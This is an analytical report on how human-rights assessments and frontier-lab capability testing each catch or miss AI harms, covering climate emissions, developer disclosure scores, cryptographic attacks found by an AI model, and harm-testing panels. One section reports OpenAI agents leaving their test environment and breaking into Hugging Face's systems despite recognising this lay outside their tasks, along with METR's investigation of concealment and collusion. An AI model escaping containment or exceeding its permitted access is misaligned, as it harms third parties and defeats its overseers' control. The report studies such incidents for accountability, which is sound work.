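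Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's activities could add the equivalent of 115.78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere between 2026 and 2030. It compares this five-year total with the annual emissions of Norway and Ireland combined, which makes the figure sound larger than it is. The estimate averages about 23 million tonnes a year, roughly a fifth of what the two countries emit together, which is still a lot for one company.

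The estimate is a projection from Leitmotiv's own model, and the complaint sets out the method. Any such projection depends on how fast OpenAI grows, where its electricity comes from, and how much of a shared data centre's pollution counts as OpenAI's.

*WIRED* reviewed permit documents for gas projects linked to 11 American data centre campuses and found that the projects could emit more than 129 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The review is excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations*. The campuses serve several companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Actual emissions may be much lower, but the figure makes Leitmotiv's estimate look plausible in scale.

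The complainants argue that climate change threatens the rights to life, food, water and health, among others. They ask the experts to clarify what responsibilities OpenAI has for its effect on the climate and what it must tell the public. The experts could then send an "allegation letter" asking the company to explain itself.

The experts can't order OpenAI to cut its emissions. The complaint isn't a lawsuit, although Euronews' *Does AI breach human rights?* (2026) and the complainants call it a legal action. ClientEarth hopes that support from the experts would help in later court cases against AI companies.

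Nowak and van Veen (2026), writing for the two organisations in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, overstate the legal case by including the UN Guiding Principles among the "legal standards corporations are bound by". The principles are not binding, but the experts could still find that OpenAI has failed to meet a responsibility the principles set out.

The complaint also does not fit well with the UN's description of due diligence, which concerns specific impacts on specific people. A labeller or a resident of Memphis can describe what happened to them, but nobody can trace a failed harvest to OpenAI's emissions rather than those from many other sources, so the complainants here represent almost everyone.

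Nowak and van Veen have a stronger case when they ask for information. They say they have found nothing from OpenAI about its global sustainability or how its climate impact affects human rights, and outsiders can't improve on Leitmotiv's projection until the company publishes more.

### Scoring what developers publish

Other developers also publish little about these harms. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored what developers and outsiders had reported about seven social impacts of general-purpose models. They collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties.

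A report scored 0 for a subject it didn't cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. The rules for costs were more generous, so a developer could score 1 for environmental impact just by naming the chips it had used. When two people independently scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85.4% of the time.

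Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The developers' average covers everything they published about their own models, including later reports, which tended to be more thorough. At release, university developers also happened to average 0.77, while companies averaged 0.56. Companies released most of the models, so the average for all release reports was also about 0.56.

The comparison with third parties exaggerates the gap. A developer scores zero for each subject its release report leaves out, whereas a third-party study counts only towards the subjects it covers. Reuel and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed third-party papers, and reviewers usually expect authors to explain their methods. If release reports counted only towards the subjects they mention, their average would be about 1.7, based on the published figures, which is still well below 2.64.

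The subjects that each side covers are more revealing:

| Social impact | Developer reports mentioning it at release (of 186) | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 1,388 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 465 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65 | 386 |
| Financial cost | 86 | 164 |
| Privacy | 32 | 162 |
| Environmental cost | 77 | 154 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 | 0 |

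There are more results than sources because one third-party source can supply results for many models. Outsiders mostly test what they can measure by prompting a model. They can also estimate the energy use of a model they can run themselves, but they can't find out what its data labellers earned by prompting it.

Only 15 developer reports (8.06%) mentioned labour, and no third-party source covered it. Reuel and colleagues therefore had no third-party work on labour to compare with those reports, though they write that developers reported less than third parties on all seven subjects.

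Some companies reported more than others. On environmental cost, Meta averaged 2.75, Google 1.13 and OpenAI 0.29, while Anthropic scored zero. On labour, Google averaged 0.67 and OpenAI 0.24, while Meta and Anthropic scored zero. xAI's three reports scored zero on all seven subjects, so people in Memphis could not have learned about the turbines from them.

Reporting on the environment has declined sharply. The quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models, average about 1.7 for 2022 and 0.2 for the first nine months of 2025. Scores for reporting on bias fell less, from about 0.9 to 0.6, and recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025. Newer developers that report little could explain part of the decline, but some established developers also cut back. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for its latest release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar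 trends at Google and Anthropic.

These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could score 3 for describing a poor bias test in detail, but would score zero if it ran excellent tests and published nothing. The study also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, because they covered subjects outside the seven it examined, such as biosecurity. Anthropic's overall average of 0.51 therefore does not reflect how well it tests for biological weapons. The researchers finished collecting reports in October 2025, so the study does not cover anything developers have published since.

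### Why developers leave things out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people with experience of evaluating AI: five at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and recommendations. The interview guide had interviewers show the trends before asking what explained them, so the interviewees were explaining a pattern the researchers had already pointed out.

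An interviewee who designs models at an American company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said developers were playing down bias because of the political climate. Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. An academic thought companies paid more attention to toxic content because it could damage their reputation.

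Ten people are too few to show how common these motives are, but the scores support what they said about the environment. Developers used to publish this information, so the decline looks more like a choice than a technical difficulty.

Reuel and colleagues instead attribute the silence about labour to a lack of reliable methods. This is less convincing, because a company could publish what its labellers earn, how long their shifts last and whether they can see a counsellor without any new method. The paper lists existing standards for fair data work, including the Fairwork Principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Psychological harm is harder to measure, but a company can report pay before it has solved that problem.

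Sometimes even the developer doesn't know where the data centre is. One interviewee complained that some firms renting out computing power "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". Developers need the location to calculate a model's emissions, which depend partly on the local electricity supply. Assessors also need it to find the data centre's neighbours and ask them about air quality.

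### Whether these are AI risks

It is fair to object that underpaying workers and polluting the air are ordinary corporate harms, which a clothing company or a steelworks can also cause, and that calling them AI safety risks adds nothing. Labour inspectors and environmental regulators already deal with these harms, and specialists in cyberattacks have no particular insight into asthma linked to pollution. Johnston accepts part of this objection, seeing more scope for existing trade, environmental and labour laws to prevent upstream harms than to prevent harms from a model's use.

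Reuel and colleagues reply that such burdens are inherent in large-scale AI, but their size and who bears them depend heavily on developers' choices. If evaluations leave them out, regulators and customers will underestimate the burdens of adopting a model. Only the developer can say with authority how much computing power it used or whom it hired to label data, so regulators may depend on it for this information even where the law is adequate.

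Capability evaluations are poorly suited to addressing these harms. Red-teaming a chatbot won't reduce air pollution from turbines in Memphis, and a frontier safety framework that tried to cover turbines would need a different kind of expert. Release decisions also come at the wrong time for many of these harms. By then, the labellers who prepared the training data have already read the violent text, and much of the electricity use is still to come. Contracts and planning decisions offer better opportunities to intervene.

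OpenAI's Preparedness Framework prioritises risks that are "net new", whereas the Guiding Principles apply to both old and new harms. A lab can therefore leave pay and pollution out of its safety framework, but it is still responsible for investigating them.

Safety work can also harm workers. A lab may need more people to read violent text so that its chatbot produces less of it, but its tests will record only the chatbot's improvement. The safety team could also ask the labelling firm how many hours each worker spends on such material and whether anyone has asked to stop.

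## Risks that affected people cannot report

A method that starts from affected people can miss some of the worst harms, because people threatened by a new pathogen or a flaw in encryption may have nothing to report until it is too late. The data labellers in Kenya and the residents of Memphis, by contrast, knew that something was wrong, and an assessor who asked them would have found out. A frontier safety framework can also miss serious harms, such as those to the woman in the refuge.

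### Why people may not know they are at risk

A model's most dangerous abilities may not show in ordinary use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an effort to have one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, improve on known attacks against the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model's first runs ended with messages describing the task as more or less hopeless. A researcher replied that models tend to reach this conclusion and need a lot of prompting. After several more prompts, the model found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Full AES is still secure. But an evaluator who accepted the first answer would have recorded that the model couldn't do the work, and someone using it for spreadsheets would have had no reason to suspect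 that it could.

Other harms haven't happened yet. Kaminski writes in *The Developing Law of AI* that lawsuits deal poorly with AI partly because the harm may still be only a risk and its cause may be hard to trace. Interviews have a similar limit, because people can describe what has happened to them much better than what might. The list drawn from half a million Reddit posts about AI harm doesn't mention weapons development.

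An assessor can consult anyone about a harm that would affect everyone, but hardly anyone has relevant experience. A blind cook knows things about frying an egg that a sighted tester may not, but nobody has comparable knowledge of an engineered pandemic. A nurse in a country with few hospital beds could still say a lot about who would die first. Assessors cannot consult people who have not been born, so a proxy has to speak for them.

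The need for secrecy can also rule out consultation. Participants would have to see instructions for a weapon to judge whether they would work, and each additional reader could leak or misuse them. An assessor can still ask about the consequences of an attack, such as how long a household could manage without card payments or running water. The answers would help the assessor rate the severity of an attack, but not determine whether a model could carry one out.

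### The chance that somebody reports a harm

A litigant can report a wrong deadline only after meeting the mistake and recognising it. Suppose the tribunal chatbot gives 40% of litigants the wrong deadline and three quarters of those litigants notice. The chance that any one litigant meets and recognises the harm, $p$, is then 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. The chance that one litigant has nothing to report is $1 - p$, and the chance that none of $n$ litigants does is $(1 - p)^n$. The chance that at least one reports the harm is therefore:

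$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With ten litigants and $p = 0.3$, the chance is 97%. With a hundred people and $p = 0.001$, it is only 9.5%. To reach 95%, an assessor would need nine people in the first case and about 3,000 in the second. The earlier calculation about workshops had the same form, but it assumed that everyone had already encountered the harm. If nobody can encounter the harm, $p$ is zero, and adding participants or training them better will not help.

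The formula assumes that participants find harms independently and that anyone who recognises a harm reports it. It also uses the same $p$ for everyone, though an average works if the assessor picks people at random.

Independence often fails because assessors recruit through organisations. Suppose each member of half the available organisations has a 60% chance of finding a harm, and members of the other half have no chance. The average is still 30%. But if an assessor recruits all ten participants through one organisation, the chance of a report falls from 97% to about 50%, because it depends almost entirely on which organisation the assessor contacted. Recruiting another 90 people from the same organisation would barely change it. The chance can also fall if people such as the data labellers recognise a harm but are afraid to report it.

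If a million people use a product after its release and each has a one in a thousand chance of meeting and reporting a fault, the company can expect about 1,000 reports. It can reasonably leave some rare faults to its complaints process if it can fix them afterwards. It can't rely on complaints to prevent an attack that would kill thousands of people, because the first report would come after the deaths.

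### The flaw in HAWK

Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update really comes from its stated source. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most signature schemes in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new ones that could resist it. One candidate was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

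The cryptographic scheme HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. For the smallest version of the scheme, it reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security, which would make it much less appealing.

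Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK from the NIST process the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Public consultation could not have found this. Nobody was using HAWK, so $p$ was zero. Even if banks had adopted it, $p$ would have stayed near zero, because a forged signature looks the same as a real one. A customer might have noticed missing money but blamed a stolen password.

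The case shows that technical testing is needed, though not necessarily by an AI model. In an earlier NIST contest, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. HAWK's reviewers were also looking for flaws, so the detection formula applies to them too, and they were probably far from independent. Cryptographers read the same papers and learn the same techniques, so a hundred of them can overlook the same idea. Even among the copies of the model working on HAWK, the first to look at the key idea dismissed it as infeasible, and a second made it work.

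Confirming a danger can be harder than finding it. The model took a week to discover the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack, however, was easy to check because anyone could run it.

Disclosure was easy in HAWK's case because no users had to change anything. If a model broke a scheme already in use, a public consultation about the details would give attackers the method before a repair was ready. Anthropic thinks academia, government and industry should help work out what researchers should do in that case. That list omits the people whose accounts and medical records would be exposed. Although they couldn't check the mathematics, they could say how long they would accept not being told, and which services they would want repaired first.

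### The Hugging Face breach through both methods

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before anyone there knew who the attacker was, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Only OpenAI could explain the attack, and it confirmed its role about ten days afterwards.

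METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supplied part of the explanation. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They questioned nine of its researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had done and how they had reasoned. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

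- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to hide their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

The transcripts showed, for example, that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Nobody at Hugging Face could have learned this just from being attacked.

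Every other question was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Domino and Weedon say these limits leave out "governance", which is a fair description.

They complain that early accounts of the breach and of the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concentrated on spectacular stories about models and neglected how people had designed the exercises, which other organisations were involved, where governance was weak, and what the events meant for users, developers and platforms. This criticism fits the news coverage better than METR, whose seventh question was about the design of the test. OpenAI asked for that question, and METR reported that many of the agents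 had unintentionally been given impossible tasks.

The criticism is still useful, because the two methods would need different evidence:

| Question | METR's investigation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents reason, and did they hide what they did? | Covered | Transcripts |
| Did the test contribute? | Covered | Transcripts and the design of the test |
| How far did the intrusion go? | Out of scope | Both companies' security records |
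| Did OpenAI's safeguards and response work? | Out of scope | OpenAI's staff and internal records |
| Whom did it affect, when did they find out, and what would put it right? | Not among the seven questions | Hugging Face and the people whose work it hosts |

A rights assessor would start with the last row. Because Hugging Face is a company, the assessor would focus on its staff and the people who store models and data there, some of whose datasets may contain information about others. The assessor could ask them whether anyone had told them what happened and whether they had a way to complain. But even skilled interviewing would not reveal the agents' reasoning, and the assessor would need technical help to establish whose data the intruders had reached.

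OpenAI's own report covered some of what METR left out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators published on the same day, 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and checking its claims was out of scope, so the public has mainly the company's word on the questions most relevant to accountability.

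METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. It also acknowledges that if its report was too harsh, AI companies might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident. METR says this concern affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Human rights consultants who depend on companies for access face much the same problem.

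### Mass death as a human rights violation

A defender of rights-holder assessments can answer that catastrophe has always been a human rights concern. Killing a million people violates each person's right to life, so an assessor who takes human rights seriously should care about pandemics at least as much as a frontier lab does.

The law supports this. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 to interpret the main treaty on civil and political rights, calls the right to life "the supreme right". States must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies, and may violate the right even if nobody dies. Their duty extends to companies based on their territory whose activities directly and foreseeably affect the lives of people abroad. The committee also wants states to prepare, where necessary, for "massive cyberattacks"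 that disrupt essential services. Another passage, quoted in the World Future Council's *Nuclear Weapons and Human Rights*, tells states to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state groups. Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction make up a good part of what frontier labs test for.

These duties fall on states, which need to take only reasonable measures against private threats, without imposing disproportionate burdens. The Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* reports that several nuclear-armed states argued that weapons of mass destruction were beyond the scope of the treaty. Voeneky (2018), in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, observed that debates about how to govern such risks had so far left out the human rights framework.

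An engineered pandemic would also rank at the top by severity. On BSR's sample scales, it would score 5 each for scope, scale and remediability, giving it the maximum total of 15, compared with 11 for the exposed address in the tribunal example. Under the UN guide, a low probability alone wouldn't lower the pandemic's ranking.

A severity ranking covers only the harms that someone has already listed. The assessor of the tribunal chatbot had three harms to rank because interviews and common sense had suggested three, and no litigant would have suggested a fourth involving pathogens. The assessor could add one without evidence, but if severity alone decided the ranking, anyone could put an imagined harm that kills everybody at the top. The committee's limit to reasonably foreseeable threats excludes such inventions, so someone has to show that a threat is foreseeable. For a model that might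 help a novice make a weapon, that takes an uplift study or something very similar.

Volker Türk, the UN's most senior human rights official, has relied on technical insiders in this way. On 7 September 2026, he told the Human Rights Council that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, as quoted in Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He also warned that AI that escapes its testing environment is "too powerful", according to AFP's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026). Türk evidently ranks catastrophe high, but at least by his own account, he was persuaded by the fears of people inside the industry, not by testimony from anyone it had harmed.

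Climate change offers a precedent for rights groups acting on a danger they didn't discover themselves. Affected people can describe floods and failed harvests, but the forecast of future deaths comes from scientists. Climate Rights International treats preventing the foreseeable deaths of millions of people as one of the most pressing human rights challenges imaginable.

### Values or means of detection

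Access Now, a digital rights organisation, takes a different view from Türk. It has complained that "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" draws attention away from surveillance and other abuses that are already happening. The word "never" makes this a disagreement about a forecast rather than about values, since nothing in the passage implies that mass death wouldn't matter if it happened. HAWK and the Hugging Face breach killed no one, so they don't prove the forecast wrong, but they make it harder to dismiss hidden capabilities and escaping models as science fiction.

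Some of the disagreement is about values. *Democratising Risk* argues that the dominant approach to studying existential risk defines the danger as the loss of a very large amount of future value, not as human extinction itself. That definition depends on utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people don't hold, roughly that what matters is the total good, including the good of people who may live in the far future.

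Suppose, for example, that $10 million could either reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion or save 20 women from violent partners. With 8 billion people alive, the first option saves eight lives on average, so someone who counts only people alive today, and simply adds up lives, would choose the second. Someone who also counts a trillion people who might otherwise never be born would add 1,000 lives to the first option and choose that. The argument from the right to life relies on counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Both people would list extinction as a harm, but they would disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

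Rights-holder assessments already have grounds to cover mass death and a ranking that would put it first. They miss catastrophic risks mainly because interviews can't reveal what a model is able to do. The UN human rights office seems to accept that it needs more than interviews. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, its recommendations include investing in the technical capacity for independent risk assessments that involve affected people.

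Rights-holder assessments miss some risks because affected people cannot report them. Inability is a weaker explanation for what capability evaluations miss. A frontier lab could measure whether its model can find a woman in hiding, but its framework leaves out the risk to her because the people who wrote it chose which deaths to include.

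## Whether frontier labs can combine the two

A lab that wanted to protect the woman in the refuge would need both methods. Refuge workers could explain how violent men trace their former partners, and technical testers could measure how much a new model helps these men do it. No frontier lab appears to have published a process that combines the two methods, although labs and outside researchers already carry out most of the steps separately.

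### Whom labs consult now

Google has a human rights programme, and its board reviews human rights risks, as Alexandria Walden of Google said in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025). She said that Google's AI principles build on its commitment to the UN Guiding Principles, and admitted that the company doesn't do all this perfectly. Outsiders can see from the programme and the board review who is responsible for rights at Google, but not whether a finding about rights has ever delayed a model.

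In April 2025 Anthropic published an approach to AI harms that covers physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, as well as effects on individual autonomy. This list includes more kinds of harm than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but staff can write such a list without consulting the people who might be harmed.

OpenAI has asked more outsiders for their views. In August 2025 it reported that it had surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how models should behave and compared their answers with its own rules. Respondents mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. Two months later it set up a council of eight outside experts on well-being. The experts are proxies for people in distress, and the survey didn't select people for having been harmed by a model.

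Surveying users wouldn't fill this gap, because the user in the refuge case is the man doing the searching. A lab can claim to have consulted affected people only if it has looked for the people who are harmed.

Outside testing has concentrated on other subjects. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external assessments in areas such as long-running autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which include tests of fairness and privacy.

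### One model, from planning to use

Suppose a lab is planning a model that can search the web and study photographs for hours without supervision. A combined process might run as follows:

| Stage | Who does the work | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: choose the harms | A standing panel and lab staff | One-off workshops and votes | A panel with lasting influence at a frontier lab |
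| Development: write the tests | The panel and engineers | Guidance and a few small tests | Long conversations and harms that older datasets omit |
| Before release: measure capabilities | Technical testers | Uplift studies, red-teaming, thresholds | Thresholds for harms to small groups |
| Before release: judge a sample | People with relevant experience | Paid judges in research projects | Judges as a routine part of a release |
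| After release: collect reports | The lab and outside groups | User feedback, incident databases | A route for people who never used the model |

The panel would include refuge workers and any survivors who wanted to take part, alongside people who know other harms well. Members would serve for a year or two, so the lab wouldn't have to recruit a new group for every model. They would also need some protection against the lab discarding their advice. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had built a dataset about stigmas. The researcher's team asked people which stigmas they knew of, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A lab could filter a panel's advice in the same way. Microsoft's disability researchers let contributors veto a category, and a lab could go further by publishing its reason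 for dropping any harm the panel proposed.

Engineers then have to turn the panel's concerns into tests. BSR describes the usual steps: define a harm, choose a number to represent it (such as the share of answers that are misogynistic), collect data and judge the result. It recommends using human rights to choose the harms, and its four prompts about vulnerable groups to choose whom a fairness test should compare. For red-teaming, it suggests prompts in areas where a wrong answer could lead to someone losing a right. Asking a model how to claim asylum, for example, might show that it gives false information to people who would be seriously harmed by acting on it. BSR also wants red teams to include people who belong to vulnerable groups or know their needs well, because the teams have so far been mainly technical experts from Western countries.

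A refuge worker might explain that an abusive husband is unlikely to ask a model directly to find his wife. He would ask which schools use a certain blazer, then which of those towns has a tram, then where a particular mural is. Each question is harmless on its own, so a test has to cover the whole conversation. But 19 of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* tested only single exchanges. Ten had reused existing datasets, often adopting the definitions of harm that came with them. A test built this way would leave out searches for a hidden person if the original dataset did.

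Technical testers can run an uplift study with hidden volunteers in the same weeks that they test for weapons and cyberattack capabilities. The weapons specialists don't need to show their tests to the panel or wait for the panel.

Judges come in once there are answers to read. A test could easily produce 10,000, and one interviewee had helped run a competition that produced over two million interactions, so people can't read everything. A model could do the first marking and people could check a sample, provided the sample includes answers the model had passed as safe. Suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 answers as harmful. Judges then read 200 of the flagged answers and call 120 of them harmful (60%). They also read 200 of the 9,500 unflagged answers and call 10 harmful (5%). The estimated number of harmful answers is:

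$$0.60 \times 500 + 0.05 \times 9{,}500 = 775$$

The model had passed about 475 of the 775 harmful answers, and a lab that showed its judges only the flagged answers would miss them. The estimate is rough, because finding 10 harmful answers in a sample of 200 is compatible with anything from about 260 to 850 among the 9,500. But it is much better than trusting the model's count. If two judges read each of the 400 answers, at three minutes per reading, ten judges could finish in half a day.

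Their experience would matter a lot for some answers. A model might refuse to give an address but mention the town, and a general grader might mark that as a successful refusal. Someone who has been followed could point out that the town has only one primary school, so the pursuer would only have to wait outside it.

### What companies learn after release

The last stage is currently the weakest. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models. The 13 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not xAI, whose Grok produced the flood of sexualised images (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). Two researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and divided four practices (sharing usage information,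 enabling research on social impact, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback) into 19 smaller activities.

Partnership on AI found that the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but how common other misuse is remains unknown. Partnership on AI rated the leading companies' progress on incident reporting as moderate and everyone else's as limited. Companies also put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on broader safety. Some voluntarily report security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society.

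Companies already have reporting channels, but built them mainly for security. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it and may earn a reward, whereas a refuge whose address has leaked may not know which company to contact. A lab could give refuges, hospitals and legal aid offices a named contact, and pass their reports to the panel before the panel chooses which harms to examine for the next model. Partnership on AI notes that companies hosting their own services can study model use without compromising privacy. Such studies could reveal a rise in long conversations about where a photograph was taken, but not what users did with the answers.

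At a UN event in Geneva in July, panellists said that most AI products reaching African, Asian and Latin American markets are developed elsewhere, without regard to local rules, data or labour markets. As a result, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), due diligence becomes a compliance exercise that the company completes before the product arrives. Pria Chetty, who directs Research ICT Africa, proposed writing human rights obligations into the technical specifications that product teams already produce, so that the obligations accompany the product into each market. The UN's B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies, is preparing a guide to due diligence on individual products. A team in Nairobi could learn from a specification what the developer promised, but someone there would still have to check whether the product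 meets those commitments.

### Late tests and pressure to pass them

A well-designed process can still fail in practice. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with it. Eleven said red-teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive repairs and a missed release date, so colleagues have a reason not to want one.

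On the fifth day of an exercise, one interviewee's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another interviewee, while testing weather software, paused the sensors that fed it. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and the furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. An engineer at an online retailer said the company didn't want to be the least compliant in AI safety but would aim to be "the second least", because regulators would go after somebody else.

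These red teams also had little standing. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. A survivor of domestic violence who joined a team like that would have as little influence as its other members.

Five of the 17 interviewees were university researchers, more than half had under a year's experience, and all worked in China, so the results may not apply to a large American lab. The other interview study's results may not apply to frontier labs either, since 15 of its 22 participants were doctoral students. Only three came from industry, because 13 of the 16 industry practitioners invited didn't take part. Still, Apollo Research, an evaluator that works with frontier labs, makes a similar complaint about timing. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders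 have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach because its causes arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

Rights assessors have said the same about products for years, and the remedy is similar. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, based on research with users. BSR also wants assessments early enough to change a product, but warns that some risks become clear only once the developers have decided what the product will do. The panel would therefore have to meet at least twice, first when the plans are vague and again when there is a version to try.

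### Staff who stand in for users

Red-teamers in the Chinese study rarely drew on research about users. One tried to take the user's perspective when probing a model. When Ren and colleagues asked the red-teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and ranged from teenagers to people who believe things easily, and one person said only the platform's customers. One firm recruited users for its red team, but it picked aggressive ones to play attackers, so nobody on the team spoke for the people an attack might hurt.

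Specialists can also be poor stand-ins for users. A company building a therapy chatbot asked psychologists for help, and they suggested standard psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires themselves were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and long ones made some users anxious, so the company shortened them. The psychologists' expertise didn't cover how people would react to questionnaires from a chatbot, and the company could learn that only from users.

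The example is stronger evidence for involving users than for involving people at risk. A user can tell a company that a questionnaire is too long, but may not know whether a shorter one will miss a suicidal person. A clinician can judge that better, so the company needs to hear from both.

### Release dates, secrecy and cost

BSR accepts that an in-depth human rights assessment takes too long to do for every new product or feature. It suggests doing one large assessment of the company and using it to draw up a short list of warning signs, such as a product that can carry out surveillance, a police customer or a country at war. Staff then check each new product against the list, and only products that match get an in-depth assessment. A model's new ability to work out where a photograph was taken would lead to one because it could be used for surveillance, but an improvement in writing code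 probably would not.

Labs can also schedule rights assessments separately from releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed four-week period. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models at the time. A rights assessor could study a lab for a few months each year and report on whatever it was selling or about to sell. If the assessor found a serious problem, the next release would have to wait. Otherwise, the lab could release models without a new study.

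Secrecy is a more awkward problem, but it limits only part of the work. The panel can discuss how men trace women without knowing that a model is coming. Judges don't need to know which model wrote an answer, and in the disability study they weren't told. But somebody outside the lab does need to know about a feature such as Grok's "Spicy" setting before release. A few panel members could sign confidentiality agreements, but then they couldn't ask their own communities about the feature, and they might later be blamed for a product they had privately opposed. An agreement that ends on the day of release would at least let them say what they had advised.

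There is little public evidence on what this costs. For example, a panel of 30 people who each work ten days a year for $500 a day would cost $150,000 a year. Staff, interpreters, travel and counselling might double or triple that. For comparison, OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model use for a single investigation. A frontier lab could therefore afford a panel, but the operator of a small tribunal chatbot can't reasonably be expected to maintain its own. Several operators could share one, or the lab could publish its tests for them to run.

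### What result should change a release

A lab can't determine from a severity ranking alone when to hold back a model, and participants at the session that Digital Watch covered didn't settle what level of risk should trigger action. Without a threshold, people working toward a launch date decide whether the panel's findings justify a delay.

BSR suggests an internal committee that can refuse a release or require particular safeguards. The committee would still need a basis for its decisions. Suppose participants in the refuge test find 4 of 100 volunteers using ordinary search tools and 20 using the new model. No existing framework contains a number to compare with this fivefold uplift. The lab could decide in advance to strengthen its safeguards whenever a model at least doubles the number found. But the same ability helps people look for a lost brother or check where a war photograph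 was taken, and a strict safeguard would block them too. Survivors and people searching for relatives could tell the lab what each group would be giving up. They might disagree, and the decision still wouldn't be purely technical, but the lab would understand these losses when making it.

A firm rule could discourage companies from looking for problems. Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in India suggested at the same session that they may look harder when finding a problem brings no automatic penalty. The weather software supports her point, since the managers stopped the testing when it began to find problems. A lab could reserve automatic stops for harms that are both grave and irreversible, such as exposing someone to a violent partner, and promise a public answer on lesser harms within, say, 60 days. Outside assessors would also make it harder for a manager to end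 a test that was going badly.

### Assessors inside the building

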